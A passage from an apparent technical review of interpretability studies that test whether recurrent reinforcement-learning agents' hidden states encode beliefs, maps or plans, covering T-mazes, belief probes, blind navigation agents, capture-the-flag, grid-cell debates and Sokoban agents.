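The agent's position accounts for log₂ 51 ≈ 5.67 of these bits, and the treasure's location accounts for 1. A network that encoded the agent's position perfectly but not the treasure's location could therefore score 5.67, which is more than the roughly 5 bits that Lambrechts and colleagues found to be the minimum for earning the maximum reward. A score of 6.5 rules this out, because at least 0.83 bits must be about the treasure. In the longer maze, the same subtraction guarantees only 0.34 bits, and the agent's success at the junction is better evidence that the network retains the treasure's location.

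An agent doesn't strictly need to know its position. It could remember one bit, walk until it sees the junction and then turn. The networks probably track position because Q-learning requires them to predict discounted reward, which rises from about 1.5 points at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction. Lambrechts and colleagues note that predicting such values usually takes a richer memory than acting well does.

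All these scores are estimates. To get them, the researchers trained a second network to give a score T(h, b) to pairs of hidden states and beliefs, high if the two came from the same step and low if they came from a shuffled list. The estimate is

mean of T over true pairs − log(mean of e^T over shuffled pairs)

With unlimited data, the estimate cannot exceed the true mutual information, whichever scoring network is used, so it is a lower bound. It can therefore rise either because the hidden state has gained information or because the information has become easier for the scoring network to extract. If the estimate uses natural logarithms, dividing it by 0.69 converts it to bits.

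### Information and reward

The researchers also used a T-maze in which 30 per cent of moves go in a random direction, and a task called Mountain Hike, in which the agent crosses mountainous terrain and observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude. In the varying version of the hike, the agent also doesn't know which way it is facing. Beliefs can't be computed exactly on continuous terrain, so the researchers approximated them with a particle filter, which applies the usual prediction and reweighting steps to a set of sampled states.

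In all the tasks, networks with more information about the belief tended to earn more reward:

| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, 50 steps, some random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These figures pool measurements from throughout training. Both quantities rise during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing designs is a little more informative. In the T-mazes, for example, the LSTM struggled to earn a high return and had the least information. The relationship could be weak within a single design, and the rank correlation for the GRU on Mountain Hike was only 0.14.

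Another difficulty is that the researchers measured information on the histories that each agent produced for itself. An agent that has barely begun to learn may wander near the start and visit few states. Its beliefs are then less varied, which lowers H(b), the upper limit on the mutual information. A further experiment with the GRU addresses this, though its stated purpose was to test whether the memory works on unfamiliar histories. Lambrechts and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, in proportions from none to all. When every action is random, the histories have the same distribution throughout training, so H(b) stays constant. The information still rose, so changes in behaviour can't explain all of the increase. It was lower when more of the actions were random, either because the memory works less well on unfamiliar histories or because random behaviour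 leads to less varied beliefs.

Networks also lose information they don't need. Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four quantities that drift at random and have no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. In the GRU, information about these quantities fell while information about the relevant variables rose, and both trends continued long after the agent had begun to act optimally. But with four drifting quantities in the T-maze, the hidden state still carried more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. One design, the bistable recurrent cell, didn't lose the irrelevant information even when there was only one drifting quantity, and with four it failed to learn the task well.

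### Networks trained only to predict reward

Mutual information doesn't show whether a linear probe could recover the belief. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, using networks that predict value but take no actions. Each network was a GRU with 50 units. It received a stream of odours and rewards, and learned from its prediction errors to estimate the discounted sum of future rewards.

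The tasks come from experiments in which mice smelled an odour and got a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The drink always came in Task 1, but in Task 2 it did not come on 10 per cent of trials, without any signal, so an ideal observer still waiting after two seconds should begin to suspect that no drink is coming. Hennig and colleagues divided time into 0.2-second steps and described each task with 25 true states, 14 for successive steps of waiting for the drink and 11 for the gap between trials.

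The belief is a list of 25 probabilities, but the networks only had to output one number, the average value of the 25 states weighted by those probabilities. After training, a linear regression from the 50 activations to the 25 probabilities still explained 61 per cent of the variance on new trials in Task 1 and 67 per cent in Task 2, averaged over 12 networks. Before training, the figures for the same networks were 38 and 41 per cent. A linear classifier trained to name the true state from the activations scored almost as well as the exact belief, which gives the best possible score.

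Training on a single number thus made the other information easier to decode. But before training, the regression could already explain more than half of what it could explain afterward.

Hennig and colleagues then varied the size of the networks from 2 units to 100. Networks with two units matched the prediction errors of a model that calculates exact beliefs, but decoding the belief from them was much less accurate than from larger networks. They conclude that predicting value doesn't require a belief-like representation.

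This is true if "belief-like" means linearly readable, but a linear readout from two units is poor partly because weighted sums of two activations can vary in only two directions. They can't closely follow 25 probabilities, however much the network remembers. The correct belief in these tasks depends only on whether the last event was an odour or a drink and how long ago it happened, which two numbers could record. So a two-unit network may have lost part of the belief, or it may hold all of it in a form that no linear readout can recover.

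### What random networks already contain

Larger networks gave better readouts even when untrained. Hennig and colleagues also fixed the recurrent weights at random values and trained only the weighted sum that produces the value estimate. With a suitable scale for the random weights, these networks predicted value nearly as well as fully trained ones, and a linear regression could also recover the belief from them.

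This works because an input sets off a different pattern of rise and decay in each unit. A weighted sum of 50 such patterns can approximate a wide range of functions of the time since the input, and the belief in these tasks is such a function. This well-known technique is called reservoir computing.

Hennig and colleagues could better separate trained networks from random ones by measuring how their activity changes over time. They started each network in its resting state between trials, gave it either one odour or one drink with no further input, and counted the steps until its activity returned to rest. In Task 2, the exact belief returns to rest about 15 steps after an odour, when the last possible moment for a drink has passed. After a drink it returns in a little over 10 steps, the shortest possible gap before the next trial. A trained network's activity should therefore take longer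 to return to rest after an odour than after a drink.

It did so in every trained 50-unit network in both tasks. In the best of the random-weight networks, the activity took around 200 steps to return to rest after either event, with no difference between the two on average. The traces also differed between tasks as the beliefs would suggest. Every network trained on Task 1, where the drink always comes and so there is never a reason to give up waiting, had a longer odour trace than every network trained on Task 2.

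This measure works better because it leaves little to fit. Given enough varied activations, a regression can find a combination that resembles the belief while ignoring the rest of the network. The return to rest involves the whole hidden state, and nothing makes a random network treat odours and drinks differently. Results from networks of different sizes also show that the two measures are independent, since a large untrained network has a good linear readout but the wrong dynamics, and a small trained network has the reverse.

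Comparing two durations is still a crude test, since a network could have the right timing and the wrong probabilities. It also requires the researcher to know how the belief should behave. In another task, the drinks were small or large in blocks of five trials, and the network had to infer the block from the last drink. An example network settled into a different resting pattern for each kind of block, as a belief would. An exact belief about the block would last until the next drink, however long the gap. In the network, the two patterns eventually merged, but only after gaps longer than any in training.

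### Testing for the belief and nothing more

A good readout also doesn't show what else the memory contains. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, devised a comparison that works in both directions. They trained LSTMs over many related tasks, as in the example of the coins with unknown biases. Ten task families involved predicting the next observation, and four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution for every family. It depends only on the numbers of heads and tails so far for a coin, and on the wins and losses on each machine for a bandit with win-or-lose payouts.

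They borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a function φ that translates each state of N into a state of M and meets two conditions:

- When both machines receive the same inputs, translating N's state always gives the state that M is in.
- N's output in any state s, for any input, is the same as M's output in state φ(s).

If each machine can simulate the other, Mikulik and colleagues count them as computationally equivalent.

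Suppose one coin lands heads, tails, heads and another lands tails, heads, heads. A Bayes-optimal predictor ends in the same state both times, with two heads and one tail. An LSTM might end in two different states because it has kept some information about the order. In that case, either LSTM state can still be translated into the counts, but the counts can't be translated back, because the same counts would have to map to two states. Translating from the network to the counts therefore tests whether the memory contains the sufficient statistic, and the reverse translation tests whether it contains anything more.

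Trained networks can't pass such a test exactly, so the researchers measured how close they came. They reduced each LSTM's hidden state to the two to four directions in which it varied most, matching the number of values in the optimal agent's memory. In the trained networks, these directions kept 88 to 97 per cent of the variance. The researchers then trained a small feedforward network to translate the states, and measured the errors in the translated states and the resulting outputs. To get outputs from the counts, they placed the translated state in the LSTM, set all its other directions to their average values, and had the LSTM compute its prediction or choice.

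The trained LSTMs behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, even when episodes ran for 30 steps instead of the 20 used in training. Translating from network to counts gave small errors in both states and outputs. Translating from counts to network sometimes gave substantial output errors. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks' memories are sufficient but not minimal, since nothing in training rewards a network for forgetting the order of the coin flips. Some of the error might also come from the method, because setting the remaining directions to their averages could itself disturb the output.

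Untrained networks complicated this test too, because in the bandit tasks the error in translated states was often no larger before training than after it. Mikulik and colleagues again suspect the reservoir effect. A large random network is likely to end in a different state after each history, so a flexible enough translator can work out the counts from that state.

The size of the networks may have encouraged this surplus memory. Layers of three units would have been enough in principle for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks learned more slowly and less reliably. The researchers therefore used 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for bandits, which left plenty of room for details that the optimal agent discards.

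### A smaller target than the belief

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that a recurrent policy controlling a physical system needs only the part of the belief that determines its action. The full belief may therefore be the wrong thing to probe for in such systems. In their setting, the part that matters is the value gradient, which gives, for each variable of the true state, how much a small change in that variable would change the future cost.

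The best-understood case has linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. There the value gradient is a fixed matrix multiplied by the best estimate of the state. If the matrix is invertible and either quantity can be linearly decoded, so can the other, so an experiment to tell them apart needs a nonlinear system. Leeftink and colleagues used the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a two-variable model of a firing nerve cell. They trained networks to bring the system to rest while observing only its voltage, and calculated 500 optimal trajectories for comparison.

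A linear regression from the true state to the value gradient explains 87.0 per cent of the variance. A linear probe could do no better on a memory that held only the state, in linear form, so only a higher score is evidence that the memory holds more than that. Leeftink and colleagues also recalculated this limit for the states that each policy visited. Of six recurrent designs trained on reward alone, only one clearly exceeded the limit, at 90.9 per cent. The GRU scored 87.0 and the LSTM 72.7. The training objective mattered more than the recurrent design. When Leeftink and colleagues added a training term that favoured hidden states from which the value gradient could be read linearly, the GRU rose to 95.0 and the LSTM to 93.2.

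The limit is a useful check for any probe. Without it, a score of 87 per cent would look like strong evidence that the GRU represents value gradients, even though a good estimate of the state would give the same score.

### Agents built to carry a belief

Designers can also build an agent around a belief representation rather than rely on reward to produce one. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network to predict the next observation and reward. All its predictions passed through a small layer that represents a probability distribution, and the policy received only that layer's output. They trained the policy, but not the memory, to maximize reward. For comparison, they trained agents with the same layers on reward alone, and applied the two-way test of Mikulik and colleagues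 to both kinds of agent.

On ordinary bandits and the easier versions of the tiger problem, both kinds of agent came close to the best possible return. Only the small layer in the predictive agents also matched the exact beliefs well in both directions. The same layer in the reward-trained agents matched them less well, so making the layer small wasn't enough to produce a close match. In the larger recurrent layers, both kinds of agent stored more information than the belief. Such a memory might distinguish "left, right, left" from a single growl on the left, although the growl difference is 1 in both cases.

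The two kinds of agent also behaved differently in harder tasks. One was a bandit with eleven arms. One arm pays 5, nine pay 1, and the last pays at most 1, but its exact payout identifies the arm that pays 5. The reward-trained agents learned to pull the informative arm first but did not use the information consistently, while the predictive agents learned the optimal policy. In the hardest tiger task, where the tiger moves and the growls are unreliable, only the predictive agents came close to the best return. Kuo and colleagues also trained both kinds of agent with a moving tiger and growls that were 70 per cent accurate, then tested them in the easier setting, where the growls were 80 per cent accurate. The predictive agents scored −15.9 on average and the reward-trained agents −25.6.

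They attribute these advantages to the better representation of beliefs. That is plausible, but the predictive agents also had an extra training signal at every step, which could improve their performance in other ways. They found that training the memory on the reward as well did not further improve the match with exact beliefs, so prediction seems to account for most of that match.

An explicit belief doesn't always help. In *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Xiao (2026) gave a recurrent agent separate running estimates of a mean and an uncertainty. The agent had to guess a hidden label from noisy readings and could wait for more readings at a penalty. It scored 0.919 on average, against 0.924 for an agent with an ordinary recurrent summary. When the noise was worse than in training, the agent with the explicit belief scored 0.650 and the other scored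 0.643. All these differences are within the variation between runs. An agent with no memory scored 0.909 in the normal version, so the task leaves little room for better memory to help.

Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, went further by using a separate filter to give the agent its belief as a set of weighted particles. The agent only has to compress these into a code that its policy can use. In one task, the agent has to name a hidden whole number between 1 and 50. Each observation is a noisy reading that always has the same parity as the hidden number, so the correct belief puts probability only on every other number.

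When Gupta and colleagues trained the whole agent on reward, their best encoder identified the right number 57 per cent of the time. When they first trained an encoder to predict the probability of each number and then froze it, three designs reached 87 per cent. Training an encoder to reconstruct the particles helped less consistently. It raised one design from 22 to 62 per cent, but made little difference in two other tasks that required comparing clusters of particles.

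This result raises a problem for relying on probes. The reward-trained agents received the exact belief at every step, so a probe on their input would have recovered it perfectly. They still answered wrongly at least 43 per cent of the time, whereas agents with a better encoder were right far more often.

### Four separate claims

"The network represents the belief" can mean at least four things: the hidden state contains the information, encodes the belief linearly, changes over time as the belief should, or influences the policy. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. A hidden state that counts growls contains the information, but not in linear form. A large random network can encode the belief linearly without having the right dynamics. Even when the format and dynamics are both right, the policy may depend on something else.

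These studies test the last possibility the least. Mikulik and colleagues came closest to testing it when they placed translated states in the LSTM and checked its outputs, but they replaced all the main directions of the hidden state at once, so the test doesn't show which part of that state the output depends on. They also compared outputs only at the step where they made the replacement, without letting the LSTM continue from the new state.

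The tiger problem would allow a sharper test. After one growl from the left, an optimal agent assigns 85 per cent probability to the tiger being there, and listens again. If a researcher edits the hidden state so that the probe reads 97 per cent, the agent should open the right-hand door. An agent with a cruder rule, such as opening a door when the last two growls came from the same side, would usually act like the optimal agent. A probe might even decode the belief accurately from its hidden state. But if the edit left its record of the last two growls unchanged, it would keep listening.

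## Maps and hidden facts in navigation and game agents

Nobody can calculate an exact belief for an agent in an unfamiliar house, because it would have to give a probability to every possible arrangement of walls. Researchers who study agents in houses and video games therefore check whether the hidden state contains particular facts, such as where a wall is or who is carrying a flag.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

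Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents with almost no senses. Each agent is a simulated cylinder, 20 centimetres wide, in a digital copy of a real house. At every step it receives its previous action, its heading, and the exact positions of itself and its goal relative to where it started. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. During training it received reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping within 20 centimetres of it. Its memory is a three-layer LSTM with a hidden state of 3,072 numbers.

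The agents always have their own location, but they can detect walls only by bumping into them. In 18 houses that were new to them, they reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time. Wijmans and colleagues also measured efficiency, which is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, with failures counting as zero. The agents averaged 62.9 per cent. An agent that simply walked towards the goal and followed any wall it hit scored 46 per cent, even with a hint at each wall about which way to turn. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, scored 83 per cent.

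An agent trained in a single house, with coordinates fixed to that house, learned nearly perfect routes there but never reached the goal in a new one. It had stored the layout in its weights, but an agent can store the layout of an unfamiliar house only in its hidden state.

To find out how far back the agents' memory matters, Wijmans and colleagues cleared the hidden state at each step and replayed only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. Replaying from the middle of a journey is slightly unnatural for the agent, so the researchers also trained agents with a fixed memory limit. These did better than agents whose memory was limited only after training. But even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest that was feasible to train, they didn't match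 an agent with unlimited memory. The agents therefore use old information, though these tests don't show what it is.

### Decoding walls and past positions

Some of the information in the agents' memory is simple and recent. The agents have no touch sensor, but they can infer a collision when they try to move forward and their position changes less than usual. A linear probe on the hidden state detected with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Using only ten of the hidden state's 3,072 numbers was enough for 96 per cent accuracy.

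Wijmans and colleagues trained a larger, nonlinear decoder to recover the layout of the house. It takes the agent's final hidden state and predicts a floor plan of everything within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, marking each square as open or blocked. They scored each plan by dividing the area where it overlapped with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for an untrained network that they led along the same kind of path.

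A decoder this powerful can learn what houses usually look like. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, although the agent had never touched the second wall. The decoder for the untrained network could learn the same regularities, so they can't explain the 20-point difference. It is harder to rule out that the memory stored only the agent's route, which would also allow a decoder to draw a fairly good plan because every square the agent crossed must be open. Giving a decoder the route itself would show how much the memory adds.

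The memory does contain much of the route. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to estimate the agent's earlier positions from its hidden state. For positions 100 steps earlier, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given a hidden state from a different episode. The errors were larger for excursions, detours that loop back to roughly where they began. Of the 216 episodes the researchers labelled by hand, 62 per cent contained at least one excursion, and excursions lasted 101 steps on average. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agents forget excursions. The decoding errors alone don't establish this, because the memory might store excursions in a form that is harder to decode.

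The same method found little sign of a long-range plan. Decoders could predict the agent's position 10 steps ahead better than chance, but not over longer distances. Their errors were especially large when the agent was about to turn back. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent wouldn't take a route it knew would end in a detour.

Results for agents with a depth camera were mixed. The trained agent scored 40.1 per cent on the overlap measure, slightly below the untrained agent's 42.9 per cent. But the trained agent scored higher, 61.8 per cent to 53.1, when the researchers averaged the accuracy on open squares and the accuracy on blocked squares. The camera shows nearby walls at every step, so these agents may have less need to remember them.

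### Giving one agent's memory to another

Wijmans and colleagues then tested whether the memory was any use for navigation:

1. The first agent walks from a start S to a target T.
2. The researchers copy its final hidden state into a second agent, which has the same design and sensors but its own weights.
3. They put the second agent at S and give it the same target.

The second agent learned to use the memories it received through reinforcement learning over many such episodes. The first agent's weights stayed fixed, so it couldn't learn to store anything to help the second agent. The researchers tested both agents in houses new to them.

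The second agent's efficiency was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 for the first. A second agent that started with a blank memory scored about 72, so the transferred memory is better credited with about 13 points than with the full 22. The blank-memory agent outscored the first agent partly because the researchers left out the 5 per cent of episodes in which the first agent failed. Failures count as zero, so leaving them out would raise the first agent's score to about 66. The hidden state of an untrained network led along the same path helped no more than a blank memory, so the benefit depends on what the first agent had learned to store.

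The transferred memory helped just as much when the second agent had to go from T back to S. The second agent also skipped many of the first agent's excursions, which supports the conclusion that the memory drops them. It also strayed from the rest of the path. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, or 0.55 metres on the return journey. These distances are only one or two forward moves, which suggests that the agent mostly cut corners, for example by crossing a room diagonally, rather than finding entirely new routes.

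The transfer is stronger evidence than decoding alone. The decoder learned from true floor plans, so its success shows only that a network can be trained to extract them when the answers are already known. The second agent learned from reward, without ever receiving a floor plan, and used the same kind of network as the first agent. Its score improved only if the information helped it reach the goal by a shorter route. The transfer also copies a whole hidden state that the first agent produced, which avoids the unnatural mixtures that partial edits can create.

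The experiment still doesn't show that the first agent uses its memory as a map, because the second agent was trained to read that memory and the first agent might read it differently. The test with limited memory shows that the first agent depends on old observations, but not that it depends on the layout in particular. A direct test would be to edit the first agent's hidden state so that the decoded layout showed a wall across an open route, and see whether the agent went around it.

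### Hidden facts in capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, probed agents in a much busier environment, the video game Quake III Arena, where two teams try to carry off each other's flags on a map that changes every game. Each agent sees only its own view of the game. It has a recurrent network that works at two speeds and an external memory that it can read from and write to.

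The researchers took 200 yes-or-no facts from the game engine, such as whether the agent was carrying the flag, had recently seen its teammate or was about to enter the other team's base. For each fact, they trained a linear classifier to read it from the agent's internal state. A classifier's score is the chance that it gives a higher output to a random moment when the fact is true than to a random moment when it is false, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The classifier for whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases scored 91 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for a simpler agent that had learned by playing against itself.

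Players can see the status of the flags on the screen, so decoding it may not require much memory. But both agents had the same display, so the gap between them must come from how their networks processed it. During training, facts about the agent's own base became decodable first, then facts about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later facts about teammates and tagging opponents.

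One neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. This information was spread over many neurons after 45,000 games, but by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it. Such a neuron would be easy to intervene on, since switching it on should make the agent behave as if its teammate had the flag.

Researchers can also observe what the agent reads from its external memory. Once an agent had found the entrances to both bases, most of the memories it read were ones it had written there. The agent could read a memory and ignore it, but these reads still come closer than a successful probe to showing that the agent uses the information.

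### The dispute over grid-like units

Position can also appear in a network as a pattern that neuroscientists recognise. Mammals have grid cells, which each fire when the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice covering the floor. They also have place cells, which typically fire in one or a few locations. Experiments link grid cells to path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

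In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained an LSTM to do path integration in a simulated square arena. The network had to predict the activity of artificial place cells and of cells that indicate heading from the agent's speed and turning. Its output passed through a layer of 512 units with dropout, which silenced a random half of them at each training step. Grid-like patterns developed in 129 of the units, but none appeared without dropout or a similar constraint. The researchers presented these grid-like units as a result of training a generic network to path integrate.

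In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found that these units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. They got much more regular hexagons by training the network to predict place cells that are excited at one location and inhibited in a ring around it, and by preventing the network's activations from going below zero. Targets with such a ring vary most strongly at one spatial wavelength, so a network that has to reproduce them efficiently will mostly represent waves of that length. Preventing negative activations then favours adding three waves at 60 degrees to one another, and the peaks of their sum form a hexagonal lattice.

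Sorscher and colleagues argue that grids arise from path integration under simple, biologically plausible constraints. But they also found that a feedforward network that did no path integration developed hexagonal grids when they gave it the same kind of place cells and a similar constraint.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete had already challenged earlier versions of this claim in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks to path integrate. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one grid-like unit. Grids appeared when the inhibitory ring in the training targets had a particular mathematical form, and the width of the targets determined the grid spacing. A closely related form, which the theory predicted would also work, produced better grids than the original in only one run out of 1,086.

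Sorscher and colleagues replied that plain targets without a ring could also produce lattices, and released code that did so. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) report that this code uses a different network with heavy dropout. When they reduced or removed the dropout, the lattices disappeared, but the network still tracked position well. They also object to having their criticism described as a complaint about fine-tuning. They had argued that the researchers chose the targets to produce grids and then presented the grids as a consequence of the task.

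Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the dispute and give each side some support. They don't regard sensitivity to settings as a fatal objection, because the brain could use the right settings. The inhibitory ring is a more serious problem, since real place cells don't show it. But path integration explains part of the pattern. Without it, models produce grids in two sets of orientations, 30 degrees apart. Adding it to the training aligns the grids, which matches real grid cells, where those that share a spacing also share an orientation.

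Dorrell and Whittington also describe experiments in which trained networks could path integrate without their grid units. Units that respond in parallel bands across the floor seemed to track position instead. A researcher who found the familiar hexagonal patterns in these networks could have wrongly concluded that the networks relied on grid units to track position.

### Training to predict as well as to earn reward

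Banino and colleagues also built their path-integrating network into an agent that searches for a goal. A second LSTM produced the agent's policy. It received the current activity of the 512-unit layer and a copy of that layer's activity from the last time the agent reached the goal. To test whether the agent used this copy, the researchers replaced it with the activity for a different location. The agent went straight to the new location and circled there, although there was no goal. This shows that the agent used the layer as a code for where to go, whatever the spatial firing patterns of its units.

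The agent, which had learned partly by predicting place-cell activity, reached the goal more often in mazes with several rooms than an agent trained on reward alone, and the distance and direction of the goal were easier to decode from the LSTM that chose its actions. It was also the only agent in the comparison that coped well with mazes larger than those in training.

These results don't isolate the effect of prediction, because the prediction targets came from the simulator's record of the agent's true position, which the reward-trained agent never had. But access to exact position can't be the whole explanation, because a third agent that received the true place-cell activity as an input also did worse than the prediction-trained agent.

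Predicting observations needs no such labels, since the agent receives the next observation anyway. It also requires the agent to remember more. Reward training penalises an agent for confusing two situations only if the confusion lowers its reward or worsens its value estimates, whereas prediction training penalises any confusion that changes what the agent expects to see. In the small tasks of Kuo and colleagues, where exact beliefs were available, training agents to predict the next observation and reward brought their memory closer to the exact belief. However, an agent trained this way may also have to remember details that are predictable but useless.

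### How actions enter the memory

The design of the recurrent network also affects which facts its memory can easily hold. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, compare ways of feeding the agent's last action into the update of its hidden state. The usual way is additive. The network multiplies the action by some weights and adds the result to everything else:

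h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + V a_{t−1} + b)

In the multiplicative version, each action has its own weights for combining the observation with the old hidden state. This resembles the exact belief update, in which the action determines which transition probabilities the agent applies to its old belief.

Schlegel and colleagues tested the additive and multiplicative updates in a ring of ten positions, only one of which looks different from the rest. The network had to predict how soon it would reach the marked position if it kept moving in one direction. With the multiplicative update, hidden states from the same true position tended to cluster together. With the additive update, they clustered more by the last action, and in a typical run they didn't separate the positions at all. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of the hidden states in a few selected runs, and reducing the states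 to two dimensions can distort the distances between them. Prediction errors, averaged over 50 runs, were also lower with the multiplicative update.

The advantage depends on the task. In a T-maze where the agent only has to remember a signal from the start, all the networks had similar typical performance, and the best one received no action input. In a version where the agent also has to turn, the meaning of an observation depends on which way the agent is facing. The multiplicative networks did best on this version, and the additive ones failed to learn it in 300,000 steps.

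A probe may therefore fail to find an agent's position because the network's design made position hard to learn. The agents of Wijmans and colleagues use the additive design, but they receive their exact position at every step, so they never have to work it out from their actions.

### A best guess or a distribution

Decoding a position or a map doesn't show that an agent has a belief state. Suppose an agent arrives at a doorway that is equally likely to be in the north or the south of a building. A belief state gives each location a probability of one half, whereas a single best guess is just one of the two, or perhaps a point halfway between them, where the agent certainly isn't. An agent that represents its uncertainty can decide to look around before it moves.

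The blind agents have no uncertainty about their own position, but they could be uncertain about walls. The map decoder produces a probability that each square is open, but Wijmans and colleagues scored the finished map and didn't test whether squares given a 70 per cent probability were open 70 per cent of the time. Even that test would be ambiguous, because a decoder may give an intermediate probability either when the agent is uncertain or when the decoder recovers information poorly from the agent's memory. The same ambiguity affects the probes on the capture-the-flag agents, and those probes' scores depend only on how they rank different moments.

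The training objective of Banino and colleagues does favour a distribution. If c_i is the target activity of place cell i and y_i is the network's prediction, the loss is −Σ c_i log y_i. The prediction that minimises its average is

y_i = E[c_i | what the network has observed]

At the ambiguous doorway, the best output would therefore be two bumps of activity, each half the usual height. Their agent had noisy velocity readings and moved to a random location each time it reached the goal, so it must sometimes have been unsure where it was. But the researchers measured only the distance between the decoded and true positions, which doesn't show whether the network represents both possibilities or picks a single location.

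Most of the experiments that test for a distribution are smaller ones with exact beliefs. The closest to navigation is Lambrechts and colleagues' Mountain Hike experiment, where the agent's hidden state carried information about a whole distribution over positions.

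## Behavioural signs of planning in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, a player on a grid of floor and walls tries to push every box onto a target square. The player can move up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square, as long as no wall or other box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes.

The player can push boxes but not pull them, so many pushes can't be undone. A box that reaches a long outer wall can slide along it but can never leave, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it away. If there is no free target along that wall, the level can no longer be solved, though this may not become obvious for dozens of moves. Boxes can also block one another, so the order of the pushes matters. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method solves every large level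 quickly.

Because the whole board is visible and memory can only save earlier computation, the game is a better test of planning than of belief.

### The Boxoban levels

Most of the research uses Boxoban, a collection of about 1.5 million levels that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) generated in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid whose outer ring is wall. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and earns 10 for completing the level. Each step incurs a small penalty, and the episode ends after about 120 steps.

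The levels come in three grades of difficulty. The "unfiltered" levels come straight from the generator. For the medium levels, Guez and colleagues trained a small network, cleared its memory at every step, and kept only levels that it failed ten times. For the hard levels, they did the same with a larger network that kept its memory. Most of the results about thinking time come from the medium set. Because this set has many levels that an agent without memory fails to solve, extra computation may help more there than on ordinary levels.

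### The DRC

These studies use an agent called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), designed by Guez and colleagues. It begins with an encoder, which has two convolutional layers that turn the picture of the board into a grid with 32 numbers for each square. A convolutional layer computes each square's new numbers from that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

Next come three ConvLSTM layers. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose hidden state is also a grid, here with 32 channels, so each square of the board has its own patch of memory. At each update, the layer computes three gates, f, i and o, and some proposed new content g, and then combines them:

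c_new = f ⊙ c_old + i ⊙ g

h_new = o ⊙ tanh(c_new)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the grids number by number. As in any LSTM, the gates control what stays in the cell state c (f), what enters it (i) and what reaches the layer's output h (o). Each layer computes its gates and new content from four inputs:

- the encoded board
- its own previous output
- the current output of the layer below
- a summary of its previous output over the whole board, made from the average and maximum of each channel

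The first layer has no layer below it, so it receives the last layer's output from the previous tick.

The three layers run three times for each move. If i_t is the encoded board, s the state of all three layers and F one tick, then

s_t = F(F(F(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Each layer has its own weights, which it reuses on every tick. The network performs nine layers of recurrent computation per move. The convolutions cover 3-by-3 patches, so detailed information can travel one square per layer, or about nine squares per move. The whole-board summary spreads less detailed information to every square at once. After the third tick, an output network with 256 hidden units turns the last layer's output into the policy and the value estimate.

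Researchers write this design as DRC(3,3), for three layers and three ticks. Nothing in it specifies how to simulate moves or compare plans.

### Performance, training data and extra boxes

Guez and colleagues listed three abilities a planning agent should have: handling unfamiliar situations, learning from limited data and making good use of extra thinking time. They chose not to define planning by what happens inside an agent.

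They trained the DRC on unfiltered levels and compared it with other networks on levels it had not seen:

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million steps (%) | After 1 billion steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet, a deep feedforward network | 14 | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| I2A, which learns a model and simulates moves | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM with three layers and three ticks, but no grid | 5 | 74 |
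| ATreeC, which has a built-in tree of possible actions | 1 | 57 |
| Value iteration network | 12 | 56 |

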